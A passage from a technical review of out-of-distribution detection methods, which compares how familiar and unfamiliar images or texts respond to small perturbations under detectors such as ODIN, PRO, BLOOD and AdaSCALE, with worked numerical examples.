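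The explanation can still hold when familiar images have fewer active units, if a larger share of those units favour the same class. Suppose brightening one pixel raises every active unit's output at a rate of 1, and each unit favours either the top class or its closest rival by a weight difference of 1. A familiar image has six active units, all favouring the top class. An unfamiliar image has ten, seven favouring the top class and three favouring the rival. The margin rises at a rate of 6 for the familiar image and 7 − 3 = 4 for the unfamiliar one.

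This version explains more than margin growth does, because agreement between active units can differ between images with equal margins. If the familiar image's units had activations of 1 and the unfamiliar image's had activations of 1.5, both margins would be 6. But this agreement is inferred from the hidden-classifier result, and Park and colleagues measured activations, not input gradients.

Another of their experiments suggests a way to test this explanation. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the normal labels, with random binary labels, with a separate label for every image (with and without altered copies of it), and with a single label for all images. The feature norm separated training images from unfamiliar ones in every network except the one with a single label. With random labels, however, it did not separate held-out familiar images from unfamiliar ones. If activation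 explains the slopes, a network trained on random labels should have unusually steep margins at its training images but not at held-out images from the same collection. Liang and colleagues used held-out images, so simple memorisation of the training set can't account for their result.

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* shows that the GradNorm score, computed from gradients with respect to the last layer's weights, is the feature norm times a measure of how far the class probabilities are from uniform. These gradients are larger for familiar images, but because of what the score measures, they aren't further evidence that class margins are steeper there. When the researchers used the predicted class as the target, so that the loss was the negative log of that class's softmax probability, familiar images had smaller gradients, as expected from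 saturation.

### Fragile features

Liang and colleagues say their finding is consistent with earlier work on adversarial examples, in which small perturbations to familiar images greatly changed the softmax score. To first order, the two effects are the same, because if a sign step raises the log score by ε‖∇ log S‖₁, reversing the step lowers it by the same amount. A familiar image that responds strongly to ODIN's step must therefore also be vulnerable to a tiny step in the opposite direction.

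So calling familiar images adversarially vulnerable only restates that their class margins are steep. It also doesn't show that unfamiliar images are any less vulnerable. To explain the difference, we need to know what makes the network so sensitive at familiar images and why that cause is absent at unfamiliar ones.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues offer an answer to the first part in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They define a feature as any function f that maps an image to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays at or above some positive γ even when an adversary chooses the worst allowed perturbation of each image. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful helps classification, but small perturbations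 can make it indicate the wrong class.

To test whether such features exist in real images, the researchers altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class. They labelled the altered image with the target class, although to a person it still looked like the original one. Then they trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled images and tested them on normal ones:

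| Labels of the training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking because everything a person could see in those images pointed to the wrong class. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The tiny perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also help classify normal images. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that, with random targets, a small part of the accuracy may come from robust features that leaked into the perturbations.

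These experiments make it plausible that a network's steepest directions correspond to real patterns in the familiar data. But they involve no unfamiliar images, and the definition of a useful feature refers only to the training distribution. Neither explains why the network would be less sensitive to the same patterns in unfamiliar images.

The absence of a pattern from an unfamiliar image doesn't by itself explain why the class margin would be less steep there. Suppose the network measures a fragile pattern with a weighted sum w · x. The gradient of this sum is w at every image, so adding a little of the pattern raises the sum equally whether or not the pattern was already there. For example, the theoretical model that Ilyas and colleagues analyse classifies points from two Gaussian distributions by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, where μ is the mean of one class, −μ is the mean of the other, and Σ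 is their shared covariance. This score has the same gradient at every point.

With a threshold, the same step can affect familiar and unfamiliar images differently. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(w · x − 1) and a step raises w · x by 0.2. The unit's output rises by 0.2 at a familiar image where w · x is 1.5, but stays at zero at an unfamiliar image where w · x is 0.5. Fragile patterns could therefore make familiar images more responsive, but only by keeping the relevant units on. That would make this explanation a special case of feature activation, with the added claim that the important units detect fragile patterns.

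If this explanation is right, photographs of unseen classes from the same collection should respond nearly as strongly as familiar images, because they probably share many fine patterns with the training images. Noise should respond little because it has few of these patterns. This fits Liang and colleagues' results, in which the step barely improved detection of the held-out CIFAR-100 classes but separated noise almost perfectly. The poor results on house numbers are harder to predict without knowing which patterns those images share with CIFAR-10.

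*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the account of fragile features, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability can have other causes. They cite another researcher's adversarial examples, which don't exploit such features. A network can't learn to classify normal images from these examples.

### What adversarial training would have to change

Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on fragile features, so it could test this explanation. In the Gaussian model, it leaves the means unchanged but replaces the covariance Σ by

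Σᵣ = Σ/2 + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4)

when the allowed perturbations are small enough. I is the identity matrix, and λ depends on the size of those perturbations. The classifier's slope in a direction is the mean divided by the variance, if the directions vary independently. With λ = 10, a direction with variance 0.01 gets a new variance of 0.137, so its slope falls to about a fourteenth. A direction with variance 1 gets a new variance of 1.19, and its slope falls by only 16%. Adversarial training therefore flattens the directions that were steep because the data hardly vary along them.

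In this model the slope falls equally at familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so smaller gradients after adversarial training would not support the explanation unless the relative difference between the two also shrank. Suppose that, at equal mean margins, an ordinary network has gradient 1-norms of 40 for familiar images and 15 for unfamiliar ones. If adversarial training changed these to 8 and 7, fragile features would be a good explanation for most of the gap. If it changed them to 8 and 3, the ratio would be unchanged and the gap would need another explanation.

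The test should also confirm that training flattened the margins. In the MNIST networks that Jakubovitz and Giryes studied, adversarial training left the logit Jacobian norm at ordinary images almost unchanged. ODIN's weak results on the robust CIFAR-10 models that Chen and colleagues tested can't replace this test, because they reflect the combined effect of temperature scaling and the perturbation step. Also, some ways of making a model robust don't remove fragile features.

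Ilyas and colleagues also made a version of CIFAR-10 that keeps mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. A classifier trained on these images in the ordinary way had some resistance to attack. Comparing it with a classifier trained on the original images would separate the effect of the features from other effects of adversarial training, although the two classifiers would still differ in accuracy.

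### Image statistics

The remaining explanation doesn't depend on the classes. Suppose a unit in an early layer detects edges by computing ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.1) from two neighbouring pixels. Where x₁ − x₂ is 0.5, the unit is on, and its output rises with a slope of 1 as the first pixel brightens. On a smooth patch, where the difference is zero, the unit is off and its slope is zero. A photograph of a clear sky would switch off many such units even if "sky" were one of the training classes.

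Low contrast is a less convincing cause of small gradients. In a ReLU network without biases, halving every pixel value halves every margin but doesn't switch any units on or off, so the gradients stay the same. A dim image would then look steep compared with other images that have the same score. With biases, dimming can switch units on or off, so it could make the gradients larger or smaller.

Low-level statistics differ between the image sets used in these experiments. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) averaged the absolute activation of each channel in one layer over all image positions. They trained a one-class support vector machine on these averages to learn a boundary around familiar examples. The best layer for detection was always one of the lower ones.

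For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, this early-layer detector had an FPR95 of 7.9% on Tiny ImageNet and 2.5% on LSUN without perturbing the images, compared with 19.9% and 8.7% for ODIN. It also detected all the noise images. A detector can evidently do well on these sets without using the features that separate the classes most clearly. Image statistics are therefore a serious possible confounder, although this doesn't show that they determine the input gradients.

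Noise provides a check. Abdelzad and colleagues used the same two kinds of random noise as Liang and colleagues, and a temperature of 1000 for ODIN. The table gives FPR95 for the plain softmax score and for ODIN:

| Training data | Network | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 20.6% → 12.9% | 25.2% → 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 38.2% → 50.1% | 18.7% → 9.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 94.9% → 61.3% | 96.5% → 68.5% |
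| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 68.5% → 89.3% | 47.7% → 59.4% |

ODIN did worse than the softmax score in half of these cases, but its FPR95 on noise was 0.5% or lower with the DenseNets that Liang and colleagues trained on all the classes of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. If the statistics of noise alone guaranteed a weak response, the results should not vary so much between networks. The failures show that noise is not always easy for ODIN, but they could come from the temperature rather than the step, because the figures combine the effects of both.

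Results on cropped LSUN support the same conclusion. Many of its patches probably show smooth surfaces, which should produce small gradients and make the step helpful. But the step helped the CIFAR-100 networks and not the CIFAR-10 ones. Both groups were tested on the same unfamiliar images and trained on similar small photographs, so pixel statistics can't explain this reversal unless they interact with what each network has learned.

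They may still contribute to the large gains on resized photographs, though resizing artefacts could also cause those gains. One could measure their contribution by blurring familiar images or changing their contrast without changing their class. If a blurred photograph of a dog had as small a gradient as an unfamiliar image with the same mean margin, novelty would not be needed to explain the unfamiliar image's small gradient.

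### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The four explanations predict different results when an experiment holds something constant. The predictions below concern the gap in gradient 1-norms between familiar and unfamiliar images, and treat each explanation as if it were the only cause:

| Experiment | Margin growth | Feature activation | Fragile features | Image statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
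| Compare images with equal mean margins | Gap nearly disappears | Gap can remain | Gap can remain | Gap can remain |
| Use unseen classes from the same collection | Gap follows the difference in margins | Gap shrinks if the classes share features | Gap shrinks if the classes share fine patterns | Gap nearly disappears |
| Train the network adversarially | Gap follows any change in margins | Gap remains if the active units still agree | Gap shrinks | Little change |

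The equal-score curves at T = 1000 come close to the first experiment, and they are evidence against margin growth as the only cause. The test with 80 and 20 CIFAR-100 classes comes close to the second. In that test, the step alone lowered FPR95 by 2 to 4 points, a small effect that different image preparation can't easily explain. But FPR95 with a tuned step is only indirect evidence, and comparing the gradients at equal mean margins would be much better.

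Feature activation and fragile features would be the hardest explanations to separate, because fragile patterns affect the slope partly by switching units on. One could record which units are active in the last hidden layer, split the margin gradient into their contributions, and repeat this after adversarial training. If the slope gap between familiar and unfamiliar images shrank, but active units still agreed more on familiar images by as much as before, fragile patterns would be the likelier cause. If the slope gap and the difference in agreement both shrank, we could not tell the two explanations apart.

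## Perturbations to which unfamiliar inputs respond more

Familiar images respond more strongly than unfamiliar ones when the perturbation is a step that raises confidence. With other perturbations, or with outputs other than confidence, researchers have found that unfamiliar inputs change more, as the original argument predicts.

### Steps that lower confidence

Chen and colleagues based their detector, PRO (perturbation-rectified out-of-distribution detection), on the observation that small perturbations can lower the scores of unfamiliar images further than those of familiar ones. PRO works with any confidence score g, such as the softmax score. It has two settings, a step size ε and a number of steps K, and does the following for each image x₀:

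1. It computes and records the score g(x₀).
2. It moves every input value by ε in whichever direction lowers the score, so that xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ε · sign(∇g(xₜ)).
3. It computes and records the score of the moved image.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has taken K steps.
5. It compares the lowest recorded score with the threshold.

For the softmax score on CIFAR-10, the example settings are three steps of 0.0003.

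PRO keeps the minimum score because a step meant to lower the score sometimes raises it. When Chen and colleagues took a large step along the negative gradient, the scores of many unfamiliar images went up. One likely reason is that the image crosses a decision boundary. Suppose a two-class network gives an image a margin of 0.5, and so a confidence of 0.62. A step that lowers this margin by 2 switches the prediction to the other class, with a margin of 1.5 and a confidence of 0.82. PRO includes the original 0.62 when it takes the minimum, so its final score can't exceed the starting score.

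To test their observation directly, the researchers took a single downward step and plotted how far the softmax score moved. The scores of unfamiliar images moved further than those of familiar ones. The CIFAR-10 model they used was chosen for its robustness, which could exaggerate the difference, but a plot for another CIFAR-10 model without adversarial training had the same pattern.

They expected robust training to help PRO because it can keep scores on familiar images above a minimum. If the average loss on familiar images stays below some value L even under the worst allowed perturbation, their average softmax score under that perturbation must be above e^(−L). For L = 0.2, the minimum is about 0.82. The proof doesn't cover unfamiliar images, whose scores could be just as stable. The main robust model was also chosen for its accuracy on corrupted images, which doesn't guarantee a low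 loss under worst-case perturbations.

On the standard CIFAR-10 models, PRO improved the average results of the softmax score, mostly in FPR95:

| Unfamiliar set | FPR95, softmax score | FPR95, PRO | AUROC, softmax score | AUROC, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 53.08% | 38.22% | 87.19% | 88.18% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 43.27% | 32.20% | 88.87% | 90.03% |
| MNIST | 23.64% | 28.73% | 92.63% | 91.00% |
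| SVHN | 25.82% | 22.34% | 91.46% | 92.35% |
| Textures | 34.96% | 32.85% | 89.89% | 89.09% |
| Places365 | 42.47% | 33.94% | 88.92% | 89.72% |
| Average | 37.21% | 31.38% | 89.83% | 90.06% |

Chen and colleagues used the OpenOOD benchmark, which treats unfamiliar images as positives, so the most confident unfamiliar images determine the threshold for FPR95. A large fall in FPR95 with almost no change in AUROC suggests that PRO mainly lowers the scores of these overconfident images. FPR95 fell most on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the two near sets, where ODIN had done badly.

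Robustness did not reliably make PRO more useful. On the main robust model, PRO reduced average FPR95 from 32.9% to 26.4%. On a second robust model it made almost no difference, and on two ensembles of robust networks it raised FPR95 from 21.4% to 23.1% and from 25.2% to 29.1%.

### Reconciling PRO with ODIN

Upward and downward sign steps change the score by equal amounts to first order, so direction alone can't explain why familiar images respond more to ODIN's step and unfamiliar ones to PRO's. If a familiar and an unfamiliar image start with the same score, but the familiar image's score is steeper, the familiar image will score higher after a small upward step and lower after a small downward one. With the same network, images and score, only one of the two steps can therefore improve the ranking of such pairs.

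The results for MNIST and SVHN fit this rule well. Chen and colleagues tested the softmax score, ODIN and PRO on five CIFAR-10 classifiers. The table gives AUROC:

| Classifier | MNIST: softmax / ODIN / PRO | SVHN: softmax / ODIN / PRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 92.6 / 95.2 / 91.0 | 91.5 / 84.6 / 92.4 |
| Main robust model | 94.1 / 95.1 / 92.0 | 90.9 / 66.6 / 92.4 |
| Robust ensemble 1 | 93.8 / 96.3 / 92.3 | 94.3 / 94.1 / 95.7 |
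| Robust ensemble 2 | 95.3 / 98.5 / 92.5 | 92.1 / 91.5 / 93.4 |
| AugMix ResNeXt | 96.1 / 99.7 / 94.5 | 90.8 / 73.9 / 93.3 |

On MNIST, ODIN did better than the softmax score with every classifier and PRO did worse. On SVHN, the results were reversed. We would expect this if handwritten digits respond less than familiar images with similar scores, while house numbers respond more. ODIN also changes the temperature, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its perturbation step, but temperature alone seems unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern.

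The results therefore conflict partly because the image sets differ. Liang and colleagues found their largest gains on resized photographs, whereas PRO succeeds mostly on sets where ODIN did worse than the softmax score. The networks differ too, and neither team showed that its preferred direction works for all unfamiliar images.

Saturation explains another part of the conflict. Take the two invented images from the discussion of temperature, a familiar one with a margin of 12 over each of nine rivals and an unfamiliar one with a margin of 5. An upward step changed these margins by 4.2 and 2.1. Suppose a downward step lowers them by the same amounts:

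| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before and after | 12 → 7.8 | 5 → 2.9 |
| Softmax score at T = 1 | 0.99994 → 0.996 | 0.943 → 0.669 |
| Fall at T = 1 | 0.004 | 0.274 |
| Fall at T = 1000 | 0.00038 | 0.00019 |

At T = 1, the unfamiliar image loses about 76 times as much confidence as the familiar one, although its margins fall by only half as much. At T = 1000, the familiar image loses twice as much confidence as the unfamiliar one. A network where familiar images have the steeper margins could therefore produce the same plots of score shifts.

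The unfamiliar image also gains much less confidence from an upward step of this size (0.050) than it loses from a downward one (0.274), because confidence has a ceiling.

A larger response doesn't by itself improve detection. When all rivals are equal, the softmax score ranks images by their margin. The downward step widens the gap between the two softmax scores from 0.057 to 0.328, but it narrows the gap between the margins from 7 to 4.9. If many pairs of images behaved like this one, some familiar images would drop below unfamiliar ones and AUROC would fall. Saturation can therefore explain why unfamiliar scores shift more, but not why PRO improves detection. To improve detection, the step has to change the ranking, either by lowering the margins of unfamiliar images more than those of familiar ones or by raising some rivals more than others.

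### PRO at a high temperature

Chen and colleagues also applied PRO to a temperature-scaled softmax score, which partially tests this account. Their example setting for CIFAR-10 is five steps of 0.001 at T = 1000, where saturation is negligible. If PRO's advantage came only from saturation, it should vanish or reverse at this setting.

On the standard CIFAR-10 models, PRO performed about as well at T = 1000 as without temperature scaling, with an average FPR95 of 31.9% and an AUROC of 91.5%, compared with 31.4% and 90.1%. The results don't include the softmax score at T = 1000 without a step, so they can't isolate the effect of the step. A rough substitute is the energy score, log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), which also doesn't saturate at high confidence. Its average FPR95 was 48.2% and its AUROC 90.0%. The downward steps therefore probably helped at T = 1000 too, which suggests that the margins of the relevant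 unfamiliar images actually fell further in these networks. Five steps may also exploit curvature that the initial slope doesn't capture, since PRO recomputes the gradient after each one.

On ImageNet, the example setting uses a temperature of T = 10 and a single step of 0.00001, which barely changes the input. This gave an AUROC of 76.5% on the near sets and 89.6% on the far sets. The top logit alone, with no perturbation, gave the same figures to one decimal place, so PRO's improvement over the plain softmax score here appears to come from the temperature.

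### More classes, weaker effect

PRO also helped less at T = 1 as the number of classes grew. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, it raised AUROC on the near sets from 80.3% to 80.8%, but FPR95 worsened from 54.8% to 56.1%. On ImageNet, it raised AUROC from 76.0% to 76.9% on the near sets and from 85.2% to 85.5% on the far sets, but FPR95 on the far sets worsened from 51.5% to 52.9%.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to familiar images being less robust in larger models. They applied a perturbation of the same size, 0.001, to models with different numbers of classes. Scores for familiar images barely changed in the CIFAR-10 model but changed more in models with more classes.

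The softmax formula could produce much of this effect without any change in the slopes of the margins. Suppose the familiar image with a margin of 12 has 999 equal rivals instead of nine. Lowering its margins by 4.2 reduces its softmax score from 0.994 to 0.710, a fall of 0.284, compared with 0.004 for ten classes. Each rival's probability is tiny, but together they are large enough that saturation no longer protects the familiar image. Real images have uneven rivals, so the effect would usually be smaller. Measuring margins as well as scores would show how much of the loss of robustness is not due to the softmax formula.

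Another set of plots shows how scores changed along two random directions for four familiar and four unfamiliar images. The softmax score varied more smoothly around the familiar images. The energy score was generally less stable than the softmax score, as one would expect if saturation provides some of the smoothness. Eight images are too few to support stronger conclusions.

### Changes between a network's layers

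A detector can also measure sensitivity inside the network, without involving the softmax. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) introduced BLOOD (Between Layer Out-Of-Distribution detection), which perturbs the representation in one layer and measures the change in the next. They designed it for transformers, the type of network behind most modern language models. They hypothesized that a transformer learns during training to turn familiar text into gradually more abstract representations, so each layer should map familiar inputs smoothly to the next, but that it learns no such progression for unfamiliar inputs.

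If J is the Jacobian of the map from one layer to the next, BLOOD's score is the square of its norm. A higher score means a rougher map and therefore a more unfamiliar input. The networks in their experiments have representations of 768 numbers, so the Jacobian between two hidden layers has 589,824 entries. To avoid computing them all, Jelenić and colleagues drew pairs of random vectors v and w, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. For such vectors,

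E[(wᵀJv)²] = ‖J‖²

This holds because every cross term has an expected value of zero, so only the squares of the entries remain. The product Jv is the response to a perturbation in the random direction v, and multiplying by wᵀ measures that response along a second random direction, w. BLOOD averages the squared result over 50 pairs of v and w.

The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, on eight text-classification datasets, and took unfamiliar text from a large general corpus. They tried BLOOD with the last layer alone and with an average over all layers. The table compares the AUROC of the last-layer version with that of the softmax score, averaged over five runs:

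| Familiar text | RoBERTa: softmax | RoBERTa: BLOOD | ELECTRA: softmax | ELECTRA: BLOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 71.7% | 72.8% | 73.8% | 78.1% |
| Subjective or objective | 74.6% | 74.7% | 78.2% | 77.4% |
| News topics | 73.6% | 62.0% | 76.8% | 80.3% |
| Question types | 96.2% | 95.3% | 97.3% | 98.9% |
| Patents | 70.2% | 89.5% | 78.6% | 96.7% |
| Product reviews | 89.1% | 93.2% | 87.7% | 91.7% |
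| Film genres | 75.0% | 85.2% | 73.8% | 90.6% |
| Newsgroups | 77.5% | 72.0% | 76.5% | 82.5% |

BLOOD's AUROC is above 50% in all 16 cases, so the last map tended to be rougher for unfamiliar text in each. The size of the difference varied greatly.

To find out why, Jelenić and colleagues compared representations before and after fine-tuning. In most cases, training moved the representations of familiar text further than those of unfamiliar text. In ELECTRA, for example, the representations of familiar questions moved further in nearly every comparison. This suggests that the maps start out rough and training smooths them where the familiar data lie, much as the first premise of the original argument assumes. But training RoBERTa on the more difficult datasets often moved the representations of unfamiliar text as much or more. In those cases, training seems to have made the maps rougher for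 unfamiliar text as well as smoother for familiar text.

Simplifying the task weakened the contrast. The researchers cut three datasets down to two classes each and trained both models again. BLOOD's AUROC fell in five of the six cases. The largest drop was for patents in ELECTRA, from 96.7% to 71.7%, while the softmax score's AUROC rose from 78.6% to 93.2%. Fine-tuning on an easy task may barely change the maps for unfamiliar text.

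BLOOD was also weak when the unfamiliar text differed mainly in topic. With half of the newsgroup topics as familiar text and the other half as unfamiliar text, its AUROC was 61.6% for RoBERTa and 62.5% for ELECTRA, both below the softmax score. It did better than the softmax score when the models had trained on film reviews and the unfamiliar texts were reviews of businesses, with AUROCs of 62.7% and 59.4% compared with 54.3% and 43.0%. The models classified the business reviews more accurately than the film reviews, so their high confidence was reasonable, but it did little to help detect the change.

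On images, the method works better in some models than in others. In a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the last-layer score separated familiar images from house numbers with an AUROC of 92.5%. In ResNets trained from scratch, the AUROC was usually close to 50%. It fell to 14.2% for a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-10 with photographs of bean leaves as the unfamiliar images, which means the last map was usually rougher for the familiar images. Averaging the score over all layers worked much better in the ResNets, with AUROCs between 78% and 87%. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that ResNets trained from scratch learn more in their lower layers, whereas fine-tuning a transformer mostly changes the upper ones.

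Maps between layers can be rough even when class margins are shallow. For example, if one layer multiplies a feature by 10 and the next layer doesn't use that feature, the first layer's Jacobian norm is large, but a perturbation to the feature never reaches the output.

### Shifts in the strongest activations

Regmi (2026), in *AdaSCALE*, perturbed the pixels but measured the response in the last hidden layer. AdaSCALE computes the gradient of the predicted class's logit and selects the 5% of input values with the smallest derivatives. It then moves each of these by 0.5 in whichever direction raises the logit, and leaves the other 95% unchanged. If a is the vector of activations before the change and a′ the vector after it, the response is

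Q = Σⱼ |a′ⱼ − aⱼ|

where the sum covers only the 1% of units that were most active for the original image.

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Q was generally larger for unfamiliar images, though it varied a lot between images. Regmi suggests that familiar images activate learned features in a stable way, while the strong activations of unfamiliar images are more arbitrary. Larger activations don't seem to explain the larger shifts, because the strongest activations after the perturbation tended to be higher for familiar images.

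Choosing the pixels at random worked about as well, but choosing the most influential pixels made detection worse. This may be because familiar images respond especially strongly to changes in the pixels that matter for their class, as ODIN's results suggest. Changing those pixels would then move the familiar activations too, making them harder to distinguish from the unfamiliar ones.

AdaSCALE's perturbation is a weak confidence-raising step, since it follows the sign of the top logit's gradient. Unfamiliar images can still respond more because AdaSCALE measures the response with Q, the sum of absolute activation shifts, which includes shifts that cancel in the margin between the top class and its closest rival. Suppose one strong unit supports the top class and another supports the rival, each with a weight of 1. In an unfamiliar image, both activations rise by 0.5, so Q is 1.0 but the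 margin doesn't change. In a familiar image, the first rises by 0.2 and the second falls by 0.1, so Q is only 0.3 but the margin grows by 0.3.

By itself, Q is a weak detector. On three near sets for ImageNet, it had an AUROC of 72.3% and an FPR95 of 79.8%. AdaSCALE therefore uses it to adjust another score. It first adds a correction based on the size of the strongest activations after the perturbation, then ranks the result against the values for a small sample of familiar images. Images that look more familiar get a higher percentile threshold p in the scaling factor

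r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the activations above the p-th percentile)

One version multiplies the activations by eʳ before computing the energy score. Suppose an image's activations are 6, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2. If the threshold keeps the top two, r is 20/10 = 2 and the multiplier is 7.4. If it keeps the top four, r is 20/16 = 1.25 and the multiplier is 3.5. An image with stable activations therefore tends to have a higher energy score.

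Averaged over eight ImageNet networks, this version had an AUROC of 80.5% on the near sets and 92.7% on the far sets, compared with 70.3% and 85.1% for the softmax score. A method that clips large activations did better on both near and far sets with Swin-B, a vision transformer. On CIFAR-10's near sets, AdaSCALE's FPR95 was about the same as the softmax score's (43.1% and 43.2%), and on CIFAR-100's near sets it was worse (57.3% and 55.6%). AdaSCALE combines activation shifts with two other signals, so these results are only indirect evidence about the shifts.

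*DAVIS* compares AdaSCALE with a newer detector, also called DAVIS, which uses the spread or maximum of each channel's activations across the image. Networks normally discard this information by averaging. DAVIS doesn't perturb the image, yet it had a lower FPR95 than AdaSCALE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with several networks. With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, its FPR95 was 15.6%, compared with 39.1% for AdaSCALE. On ImageNet, DAVIS had the lower FPR95 with Swin-B (31.7% versus 46.2%), but AdaSCALE's was 4.5 points lower with ResNet-50.

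These FPR95 values may not be comparable, because the two papers seem to count different images as the positives. For the plain softmax score with ResNet-50 on the same three near sets, both papers report an AUROC of 60.2%, but Regmi reports an FPR95 of 74.2% and *DAVIS* reports 87.1%. The 46.2% for AdaSCALE matches Regmi's published value, so the comparison probably mixes the two conventions. AUROC avoids this problem and gives the same ordering as FPR95. On the near ImageNet sets, the best AUROC for DAVIS was 82.2% with Swin-B, compared with 74.6% for AdaSCALE, and 76.3% with ResNet-50, compared with 79.0% for AdaSCALE. AdaSCALE therefore remains competitive on ResNet-50 but not across all networks.

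### Gradients of the log density

Another approach measures how quickly an estimated probability density changes around the input. Grathwohl, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model and You Should Treat It Like One*, use a classifier's logits to define a density over images:

log p(x) = log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)) − log Z

The constant Z, which makes the density integrate to 1, is impractical to compute, but the gradient of log p(x) does not depend on it. The approximate-mass score is −‖∇ log p(x)‖₂, so an image counts as familiar if the log density around it is nearly flat.

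An image can have high density without being typical. A narrow spike of density can contain almost no probability, because probability also depends on the volume of the region. Real samples should come from regions that contain a lot of probability, where the density presumably changes slowly. If the density is high at an image but falls steeply around it, the image is probably on a spike and not a typical sample.

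This heuristic is plausible but doesn't hold for every distribution. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the log density is −‖x‖²/2 plus a constant, so the norm of its gradient is ‖x‖. Typical samples lie about √3,072, or 55, from the origin, so the gradient norm there is also about 55. At the origin the norm is zero, so the approximate-mass score would rank the origin as the most familiar point, although almost no samples fall near it.

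Grathwohl and colleagues found that the score detected unfamiliar images better than the density itself in energy-based models, which learn a density without computing Z. The score was unreliable in generative models that compute the density exactly. It also isn't safe to use with an ordinary classifier, because ordinary training doesn't determine the density. Adding the same amount to every logit changes log p(x) but not the training loss. The researchers therefore trained their classifier to model the images as well as the labels.

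An unfamiliar input can have a steep log density and still respond weakly to a confidence-raising step. The gradient of the log density is Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ, the average of the logit gradients weighted by the class probabilities, whereas confidence depends on the differences between logits. In the two-class example used earlier to test the Jacobian norm, the logits have slopes of 5 and 4 at the unfamiliar input and 1 and −1 at the familiar one, and the top class has a probability of 0.731 at both. The log density is therefore about ten times as steep at the unfamiliar input, with a slope of 4.73 compared with 0.46, but the margin between the logits is half as steep, with a slope of 1 compared with 2.

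## Whether sensitivity can be read as unfamiliarity

Unfamiliar inputs respond more than familiar ones to some perturbations and less to others, so it is doubtful whether we can infer that an input is unfamiliar from a large change in its output under a small perturbation.

Reading a large response as a sign of unfamiliarity requires a standard for "large". One option is to run held-out familiar images through the same network with the same perturbation, and count a response as large if it exceeds the responses of 90% of them. Large responses must also be more common among unfamiliar inputs than among familiar ones, and much more common if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one image in 100 is unfamiliar, and 80% of unfamiliar images and 10% of familiar ones have a large response. Among 10,000 images, 80 unfamiliar and 990 familiar ones then have a large response, so only 7.5% of the images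 with a large response are unfamiliar.

### Rescaling the score

Suppose a detector ranks images by a confidence score s. Replace s with t = φ(s), where φ is any function whose slope φ′ is always positive. Then, for any images a, b and x:

- t(a) > t(b) exactly when s(a) > s(b), because φ is increasing.
- ∇t(x) = φ′(s(x)) ∇s(x), by the chain rule.

Applying a differentiable, strictly increasing function φ to the score doesn't change how the images rank, so AUROC and FPR95 stay the same. But it multiplies each image's gradient by the slope of φ at that image's score. If two images have different scores and nonzero gradients, we can choose φ to make either image more sensitive than the other.

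For example, a familiar image might have a softmax score s of 0.99 and a gradient 1-norm of 0.10, and an unfamiliar image a score of 0.70 and a 1-norm of 0.84. The unfamiliar image's gradient is then 8.4 times as large. Replacing the score with its log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), multiplies each gradient by 1/(s(1 − s)). The 1-norms become 10.1 and 4.0, so the familiar image's gradient is now 2.5 times as large, even though the network and the images are the same.

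The order of the group averages can reverse too, though not always. An average slope adds up the contributions of images at each score, and φ changes how much each score counts. A reversal is possible if familiar images contribute more at some scores and unfamiliar images contribute more at others. This condition is likely to hold in practice, because familiar images tend to have higher scores.

Chen and colleagues state the observation behind PRO as an inequality between averages of this kind. They claim that the largest change in score that any perturbation within a fixed limit can cause is, on average, larger for unfamiliar images. Whether this is true can depend on the scale of the score, but PRO would detect unfamiliar images equally well even if a rescaling reversed the inequality. Rescaling leaves the sign of every gradient unchanged, so PRO takes the same steps and visits the same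 images, and its lowest recorded score is φ of the old one.

Comparing images with equal scores avoids this problem. If s(a) = s(b), rescaling multiplies both gradients by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. For finite steps, the ratio of the two score changes can differ after rescaling, but their order can't, because the image that ends with the higher s also ends with the higher t. This holds only for rescalings of a single score. Changing the temperature isn't such a rescaling, because it can reorder images with uneven margins, so an equal-score result at T = 1000 may not hold at T = 1.

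### Inputs far from the training data

Fixing the scale of the score doesn't ensure that sensitivity grows with unfamiliarity. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU network arbitrarily confident.

The proof follows the ray of inputs αx as α grows. A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, and each is convex, so a ray that leaves one can never return to it. The ray must therefore enter a last region and stay there. In that region the logits are f(z) = Vz + a, for some matrix V and vector a. Let vᵢ be the row of V for class i, and let k be the class for which vₖ · x is largest. The margin over a rival j is

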